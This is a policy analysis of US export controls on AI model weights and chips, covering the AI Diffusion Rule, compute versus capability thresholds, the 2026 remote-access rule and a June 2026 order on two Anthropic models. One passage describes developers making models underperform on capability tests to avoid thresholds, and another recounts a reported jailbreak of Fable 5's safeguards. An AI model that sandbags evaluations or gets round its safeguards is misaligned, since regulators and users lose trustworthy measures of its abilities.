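Some transfers covered by the US rules did not need a license. The Paris laboratory could have sent its model to a German company under the same exception that an American developer would use, but it would have had to apply to the US government for a license to send the model to a Brazilian bank.

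The provision would also have applied to Chinese companies that train on rented chips. If Alibaba trained a closed model of this size on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it would have needed a US license to copy the weights to its own computers in Beijing. This would have been very hard to enforce, because copying takes minutes and leaves nothing for customs officers to inspect. Alibaba could also have avoided the rule by publishing the weights.

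Models trained inside the United States could also reach foreign companies through their American subsidiaries. If a cloud company in Virginia trains a model for the American subsidiary of an Indian firm, handing over the finished weights is not an export, but the subsidiary can then send them to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it meant to export the model. If so, the cloud company should either apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

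### Three customers for one model

Suppose an American developer wants to send the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations to a Dutch manufacturer, a Brazilian bank and a Chinese internet company. In principle, all three transfers require a license.

The Dutch company could use a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, so the developer would not have to apply for a license. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws, lists the eligible places: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. A company qualified if it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in these places. The Dutch company could keep the weights in the Netherlands or in its own data center in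 Brazil, as long as the building met the security conditions, but not in Macau or a D:5 country.

The Brazilian bank had no such exception. The developer would have had to apply for a license, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. Opening an office in London would not have helped the bank, because its headquarters would still be in São Paulo. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were also not on the list, so a Polish company faced the same presumption even though Poland belongs to NATO.

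The Chinese company faced the same presumption of denial as the Brazilian and Polish ones. The rule treated middle-tier countries differently from China for chips, but its review policy for weights only separated customers based in listed countries from everyone else.

| | Dutch manufacturer | Brazilian bank | Chinese internet company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer send the weights without applying? | Yes, if storage meets the security conditions | No | No |
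| BIS's starting point if the developer applies | Approval | Denial | Denial |
| Could a US company keep its own copy in the customer's country without applying? | Yes, if storage meets the conditions | Yes, if storage meets the conditions | No |
| New limits on remote access to the model | None | None | None |

The last two rows show the main practical difference between Brazil and China. An American developer could have run the model in a data center in São Paulo and served Brazilian customers from there without giving them the weights, but it could not have run the model in a data center in Shanghai to serve customers the same way.

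BIS said it was strict, and wanted to examine each application closely, because files spread easily. One diverted copy of the weights can supply everyone who wants it, while a diverted shipment of chips contains only a fixed number. The presumption was only a starting point, so BIS could have approved a careful Brazilian bank and refused the Chinese company, but nobody found out how it would have used this discretion.

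The rule was less strict about staff, waiving the license requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed country. An American laboratory could therefore let a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff work with the weights without a license under this entry. Without this exemption, the control would have disrupted laboratories that depend heavily on Chinese researchers.

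### Guarding the copies

The license exception applied only if the place storing the weights met three groups of security requirements, which AGORA reproduces in full. Companies had until January 2026 to comply.

The first group concerned the building and its computers. They had to meet the standard the US government sets for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes.

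The second group was designed to stop people from extracting the weights over a network. The weights had to be stored on machines that no other organization used. The operator had to review every direct or indirect connection to them, work out the data rate each connection needed for its ordinary purpose, and cap it at that rate. If the cap was high enough to transmit the whole model within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface that the operator had secured against extraction.

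A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take six months to transfer at about 2.2 gigabytes a day, or 25 kilobytes (roughly 4,000 words of plain text) a second. A popular chatbot sends out more than that, so any large commercial service would have needed the narrow interface. A small research office that rarely moved data could have stayed under the limit.

The third group concerned people. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access. They had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another D:5 country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one of those countries. They also needed a program to detect employees who might steal the weights.

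These requirements would have done little to prevent theft from the developer's offices, because they applied to copies sent abroad under the exception, and most of the valuable weights were in the United States. BIS observed that developers kept tight control of their most advanced closed weights.

### What the rule left alone

The rule would not have stopped a customer in China from using an American closed model over the internet. BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on applications and programming interfaces, the two usual forms of remote access. It considered this a strength, because people everywhere could benefit from the models while the weights stayed in guarded buildings. The conditions for approved data centers abroad also permitted remote access, and this would change only if the United States put equivalent limits on computing power at home.

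The rule would have let a Chinese laboratory pay to run a thousand copies of an American research agent to write its training code, if the developer was willing to sell access, but would not have let it buy the weights. American developers' own terms of service, which exclude China, therefore restricted Chinese access to research agents more than the export rule did.

The entry also did not cover the methods used to train a model. BIS thought that others could often copy or work out a model's design and code more easily than they could train new weights. It reasoned that the design would be of little use without the weights, and that others could not train their own without thousands of advanced chips. This argument is strongest when progress comes from larger training runs. If progress comes mostly from better methods, the uncontrolled knowledge becomes more valuable and the 10^26 threshold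 becomes less meaningful.

BIS justified the rule by citing the risk that AI could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks, speed up military planning and enable mass surveillance. It did not mention automated AI research. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, but someone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. This is a good argument for controlling weights more strictly than remote access. It does not apply to research agents in the same way, because safeguards would not normally block a request to improve a training script.

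### An earlier control on AI software

BIS had controlled AI software once before, in January 2020, when it required a license to export certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The requirement applied to every destination except Canada. It covered only software that let users mark objects such as vehicles or houses in an image, adjusted the samples for size, color and rotation, trained a network on them, and then used the network to find similar objects.

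An exporter could compare its product with that description and know whether it needed a license. The description was also narrow enough to exclude almost all other AI software. A general-purpose model has no such list of functions. It can help with both military and civilian work, and nobody knows everything it can do when training ends. In 2025, BIS therefore controlled models by the number of operations used to train them, as a proxy for what they could do.

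### Does the threshold find the right models?

This choice had reasonable grounds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny, because it rises with ability and risk, regulators can quantify it early, and outsiders can verify it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must report to the government. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its stricter duties, and China has since used the American figure.

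But mistakes matter less when a threshold only selects models for further scrutiny than when it determines which exports need a license. If the threshold selects a harmless model, the regulator can examine the model and clear it. BIS's rule provided no further review for models trained with fewer operations than its threshold, so their weights could be exported without a license under ECCN 4E091, however capable the models were.

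BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, just above the models that existed at the time. Models below the threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS expected the next generation, at or above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that a model could be highly capable without crossing the threshold of 10^26 training operations. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year fell below the threshold, some of them well below it. They included some models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing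 power Anthropic needed.

The rule might have covered Anthropic's very best models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out, in a discussion under the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that "most" allows for the largest ones, such as Mythos, to have used more. The post also says that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, as BIS's count does. The two counts could still differ because BIS sometimes added the operations of other closed models that had supplied training data, so a model might be under the threshold on Anthropic's count and over it on BIS's. Even so, several of the most capable models of 2026 would probably have needed no license.

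Better training methods explain how this could happen. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the efficiency of AI methods improves about sixfold a year. If so, the number of operations needed to reach the ability that took 10^26 at the start falls to

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

after t years. After one year it is about 1.7 × 10^25, and after two years about 2.8 × 10^24. The same arithmetic shows what happens to an uncontrolled model. If a developer spends the same 7.2 × 10^25 operations a year later, using the improved methods, it gets a model as good as 4.3 × 10^26 operations would have bought originally. The first version would have been under the threshold by a modest margin, and the second, which would also need no license, has the ability of a model far above it.

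The sixfold figure is an average, and the pace may differ between kinds of ability. Developers also keep many of their best methods secret, so a foreign laboratory with fewer operations might not get the full gain. But the error from a fixed threshold grows every year, and BIS had ensured that its threshold could only rise. Even if the true rate were only threefold a year, the same ability would need just 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

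The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California safety law, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic's training was more efficient. These proposals concern domestic safety rules rather than export controls.

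If better methods let developers reach a given ability with one-sixth as many operations each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress. After that, equally capable American models again fall below it. A lower threshold also runs into BIS's own objection to controlling smaller models. When a given ability needs fewer operations, more foreign laboratories can produce it themselves, and withholding American weights achieves less.

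### Thresholds based on ability

The alternative is to measure what a model can do. BIS expected that better measures might appear and promised to consider them. It already relied on benchmarks to identify the best open model for its exclusion of closed models.

One candidate is a single score that combines many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how such a score works, based on the method of Ho and colleagues. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that testing organizations use to compare candidates who answered different questions. The usual form of the model is

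expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (M − B)))

Here *M* is the model's ability, *B* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores one half. The calculation estimates *M* and *B* for all models and benchmarks together. It doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, and new benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy.

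A regulator could require a license above a certain M. This threshold would automatically account for better methods, because it depends on the score regardless of how many operations produced it. It would also need updating less often than a threshold based on operation count.

The estimates are not precise, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the law set the threshold at 155, nobody could tell whether this model needed a license. The developer could count the model's training operations much more exactly. A regulator could control every model whose range reached the threshold, but that would include some models whose true scores were below it.

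Exporters would also have a reason to make their models score badly. A developer could give the model little time per question, withhold tools, or train it to do poorly on the test. The customer could later undo this with more training and better software around the model. The government would need its own testers, with full access to each system and enough time to bring out its best performance.

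An average score can also hide a relevant ability, since a model could be mediocre at law and history but excellent at finding software flaws or improving training code. BIS's concerns suggest a need for separate tests for weapons and hacking, and concern about automated AI research would require another. Amodei's June 2026 proposal uses an operation count only to select models for independent testing. If the operation threshold were low, this would fix much of what was wrong with ECCN 4E091, although the tests are still immature.

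Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their own progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. That stage is highly relevant to research agents, so an export threshold based on loss alone could miss much of their ability.

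Export law leaves time to measure a model's ability, because the weights can be tested after training and before they leave the country. A safety regulator, by contrast, may want to intervene before training starts, when only the planned number of operations is known. Testing before export would lose the exporter some sales but would not delay its research.

Access to models that developers keep to themselves is a harder problem. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. A government can ask an American developer to submit such a model for testing, but it would have much more trouble testing a closed model in Abu Dhabi that the foreign direct product rule was meant to cover. It might have to use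 the cruder method of estimating the operations from the number of chips and the months they ran.

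## The withdrawal of the 2025 rule and the turn to computing power

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS promised one regulation to formalize the rescission and another to replace the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) pointed out that BIS did not say when the replacement would come or what would be in it. The formal rescission took another eighteen months, and the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed model weights, stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026.

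Many accounts wrongly date the repeal to May 2025, including Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) more carefully says that the Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission.

The difference mattered to exporters because a press release cannot amend a regulation. Legally, a company that sent a large closed model's weights to a Brazilian bank in early 2026 still needed a license. BIS had promised not to enforce this requirement, but the government generally has five years to bring an export case, and later officials might have decided to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that companies did not know which parts of the rule were still valid, since some parts had only codified older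 BIS guidance.

### A dispute about chips

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. The remaining countries, well over 100, were in a middle tier with quotas.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward the quota, and companies that met security standards could apply for more. American cloud companies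 could get a general approval to build data centers in middle-tier countries, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The middle tier, which included Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore, drew most of the criticism. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the quotas would push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. BIS gave similar reasons for withdrawing the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." None of these reasons was specific to weights, although Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) described the control on weights as the first of its kind.

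The rule's defenders also argued mainly about chips. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 as a way to protect America's lead in computing power. It wanted BIS to lower the limit on small orders that needed no license, because smugglers could exploit it, and to let middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips. Quotas also had an advantage over a simple ban on sales to China because they limited how many chips a middleman in Malaysia could collect for Chinese customers, whether it planned to smuggle the chips or rent them out.

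American developers were already keeping the weights of their best models on their own computers or those of close partners. The control on weights would have required little change from them, which probably explains why they didn't fight it. The government withdrew it because of a dispute about something else and never publicly explained why closed weights should no longer need a license.

### Promoting exports

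The administration set out its own policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips and data centers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as medicine or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the group can get government help such as loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk.

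The new program is based on the dependence argument, that foreign customers who build on American AI will not build on Chinese AI. The AI Diffusion Rule rationed what middle-tier countries could buy, while the program subsidizes sales to them. The order still requires every package to comply with export controls. Sellers choose how to supply a model, and can include one that runs in a data center in the customer's country without giving the customer the weights.

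BIS also became more willing to allow chip sales to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), this reopened a way to sell Nvidia's H200 just as Congress was considering limits on renting such chips. The institute thought the two developments sent mixed signals.

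### Why BIS turned to rented chips

Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a US license to buy advanced chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one. Renting needed no license because BIS had decided in a 2009 legal opinion that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, a position it confirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies rented chips this way. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was remotely using about 2,300 leading chips.

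BIS took a first step on the day it announced the rescission, when it warned that existing controls might apply to the use of American chips to train models for Chinese companies. But those controls applied only if the supplier knew that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a customer with such plans would be unlikely to disclose them.

The administration was already preparing a broader rule in August 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. A scandal made the subject urgent in November. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to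 block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and that the Treasury secretary accused Commerce of acting too late.

BIS released the new rule on November 16, a few days after Huang resigned. Johnson (2026) points out in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS gave the public no notice or chance to comment beforehand. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

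### The license for data centers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates what happens to advanced chips, without declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A seller needs a license to export the chips if it knows that they will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume of computing power" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The data center may be in any foreign country, and it may supply the computing power directly or through an intermediary.

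If a data center buys chips for local customers and later takes on a Chinese customer, BIS treats this as a change in the chips' use that requires a separate license. The data center's owner or operator must get the license even if they took no part in the original sale. The requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server, however small the American share of the server's value is.

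"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. For H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Under this provision, a data center therefore needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai start-up, but not to rent it 700. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about three times the limit even if they were only as fast as H100s. The limit is about 330 chips for Nvidia's B200, which is more than twice as fast as the H100.

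This is a low limit for training a leading model. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights. But the limit, like that threshold, does not account for improvements in training methods, which let the same chips achieve more each year.

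BIS adds up computing power across data centers that work as a unit, sharing resources and balancing work. A customer could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected owners without any owner needing a license. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would work much better for hundreds of small experiments, which can run separately.

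Data centers that were already supplying more than the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions." BIS is threatening their supply of new chips, which a data center needs to grow. It is less clear whether BIS could also punish them for past rentals. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that supplying Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent was legal until the rule came out. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

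BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It may approve many of them, especially since it now considers direct sales of some chips to China.

### Recommender systems and ownership checks

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, which use large numbers of chips for this purpose.

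It also complicates enforcement, because the same chips can recommend videos or train a language model. If ByteDance rents 5,000 chips for recommendations, the data center's operator has to find out whether ByteDance uses them for anything else. The operator usually knows how busy the chips are, but may have promised customers not to look at their software or data.

BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A Singapore company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Shanghai, but it appears not to if it has no parent in China, even if Chinese citizens founded it and run it from Singapore. Some Chinese laboratories could therefore move their headquarters, but a move only on paper would be risky because the due-diligence duty also covers control by people in D:5 countries.

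This approach is much easier to apply than the May 2025 warning. A data center operator can look up a customer's owners and count the chips the customer rents, but could seldom learn what a finished model would be used for. The drawback is that, unless BIS grants a license, the rule restricts a Chinese laboratory studying crop diseases as much as one working for the army.

### Five more countries

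BIS also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers buyers there more likely than normal to divert chips elsewhere. Smuggling chips to China was already illegal, but BIS can now stop a seller before the chips leave. The Commerce secretary can add other countries.

The requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these exempt sales require monthly reports. Amazon can therefore fill a data center in Singapore without a license, while a local competitor has to apply for one. This fits the export program well, since customers in Singapore still get American computing power but are more likely to get it from an American company. However,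 the other half of the rule still applies to Amazon, which would need the data-center license to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Alibaba.

The table compares the two rules for a local company that wants thousands of advanced chips and has no Chinese customers.

| Buyer's country | AI Diffusion Rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No quota | No license |
| Poland | Quota | No license |
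| Malaysia | Quota | License |
| Saudi Arabia | Quota | License, as before 2025 |
| China | Presumption of denial | License, with case-by-case review for some chips |

The 2026 rule drops the restrictions that offended allies most and keeps some for the places where officials suspect smuggling. Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule can fairly say that it would have limited sales to Malaysia a year and a half earlier. But it would also have rationed chips to Poland and Switzerland, and its quotas limited the number of chips regardless of who rented them.

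BIS could also punish governments that tolerate evasion. The United States may restrict imports from those countries, require licenses for more of their chip purchases, or ban exports to particular companies there.

Another part of the rule closes a way around all these restrictions, which is to design AI chips in China and have a foreign factory make them. BIS already presumed that advanced processors of this kind were controlled AI chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country where such chips require a license.

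### How it slows automated AI research

The rule can slow automated AI research even though it does not control models and its main provisions do not mention research agents. A laboratory needs chips both to run its agents and to carry out the experiments they design.

Take the laboratory from the earlier illustration, which spent a quarter of its time waiting for experiments and doubled its pace by using agents that did everything else three times faster. Suppose it loses two thirds of its chips, so that its experiments take three times as long. If c is the factor by which experiments slow down, its pace becomes

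R = 1 / (c × w + (1 − w)/a)

With w at one quarter, a at 3 and c at 3, R is 1, so losing the rented chips cancels the whole benefit of the agents. The laboratory returns to the pace it had with all its chips and no agents.

The agents also need chips if the laboratory runs them itself. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one copy of Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights takes at least 35 chips. A laboratory that rented 758 H100s could hold at most 21 copies, which would leave almost no chips for experiments. Each copy can serve many agents at once, so the laboratory would need far fewer copies, but any chips it uses for agents are unavailable for experiments.

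The real loss will probably be smaller than in the example. Chinese laboratories can use Huawei's chips, buy some American chips under license, and rent others in small lots. The companies with the most to lose are those that trained their largest models on chips rented abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have done. French laboratories lose nothing, and Brazilian ones can rent from American companies without a license.

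### What the rule leaves open

The rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States. It requires a license for exports, for shipments from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a foreign country. None of these happens when Nvidia delivers chips to a data center in Virginia, and BIS says the rule is aimed at overseas data centers.

The repeal also ended the license requirement for the weights of large closed models trained abroad on American chips, so Alibaba can copy such a model from Malaysia to Beijing without a license from BIS. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so BIS has to either control the computing power before training or send a letter to a particular company afterward.

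The largest gap for research agents is remote access to a finished American model. According to Wiley's alert, BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on a server in the United States is not an export, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The rule narrows BIS's older position on computing power but does not overturn it. A Chinese laboratory that pays an American developer for a research agent's work therefore needs no license under the rule.

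There may be an exception for very large customers. The rule covers computing power that a data center supplies "to or for" a Chinese company, even indirectly. If an American developer used thousands of chips in Japan to answer one Chinese customer's requests, BIS could argue that it was supplying computing power for that customer, and the developer could reply that it was selling answers. The question would not arise if the chips were in Virginia, so most sales of hosted models are still governed by the developers' own terms of service.

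## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government used export law for the first time to stop foreigners from using American AI models over the internet. The restriction covered two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 to June 30. Officials were worried about hacking rather than research, but both models were among the best research agents on sale.

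### From voluntary review to a license requirement

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

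Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose the partners. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorize a mandatory license for releasing a new model. He did not mention automated AI research.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, before the framework existed. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If they flag a request as concerning hacking, biology or chemistry, or as part of a distillation attempt, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to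 a small group of organizations that defend important software and infrastructure.

The classifiers would not normally stop someone from using Fable 5 for AI research, and the model is good at it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 worked on a genomics problem for over a week with little human input, and designed and trained a specialized AI model that outperformed a model 100 times larger from a recent paper in *Science*.

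At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

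The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans needed no license, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

### The reported flaw in Fable's safeguards

The government acted after Amazon reported that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

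David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused because it put continued sales ahead of safety, so the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

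Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It thought recalling models for flaws this small would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

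Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on June 30. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic then tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

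If those tests are right, the order did not keep the demonstrated abilities away from foreign hackers, who could have used Kimi. But the tests don't show how much more a determined attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with similar methods. Only its safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behavior, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although Anthropic disclosed at launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test.

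Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the government had evaluated the risks itself and that such assessments take place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group in the Commerce Department.

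That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's staff may have changed their minds, or officials may have judged even strong safeguards inadequate for so capable a model, but outsiders can't tell without the evaluation.

Some observers suspected a different motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a developer had to do about it.

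### Lists of approved partners

Lutnick first eased the restriction on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes his second letter, which removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic, these are American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

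The letter did not change the rules for Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. For the next few days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5.

| User and model | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | After June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign member of the public, Fable 5 | License | License | No license |
| American member of the public, Fable 5 | No license, but Anthropic had switched it off | No license, but still switched off | No license |
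| Foreign employee of a listed organization, Mythos 5 | License | No license | No license |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic, Mythos 5 | License | No license | No license |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic, Fable 5 | License | License | No license |

This makes more sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models than if it wanted to restrict the more dangerous version. Mythos 5 had a few known customers, while Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people whose identities it could not check.

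Another developer, apparently OpenAI, took a similar approach the same day without any known license requirement. It had shown its next models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" toward a wider release within weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI had said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

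Partner lists avoid the problem that forced Anthropic to shut down its models for everyone, because a developer can verify the staff of a hundred organizations much more easily than it can verify the public. It can also keep serving those organizations during a dispute. The government could control access to research agents the same way, approving a university in Toronto but not a laboratory in Shanghai, without having to pick out suspicious research from thousands of ordinary coding requests.

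The drawback is that someone has to choose the partners. Officials have not published criteria for either list, and a company left off has no obvious way to appeal. If a research agent doubles the pace of some work, a month of early access gives a listed company an extra month's progress over a rival that has to wait. A list meant to protect power grids could therefore affect competition in ordinary markets, particularly if officials keep it longer than planned.

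On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, he said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

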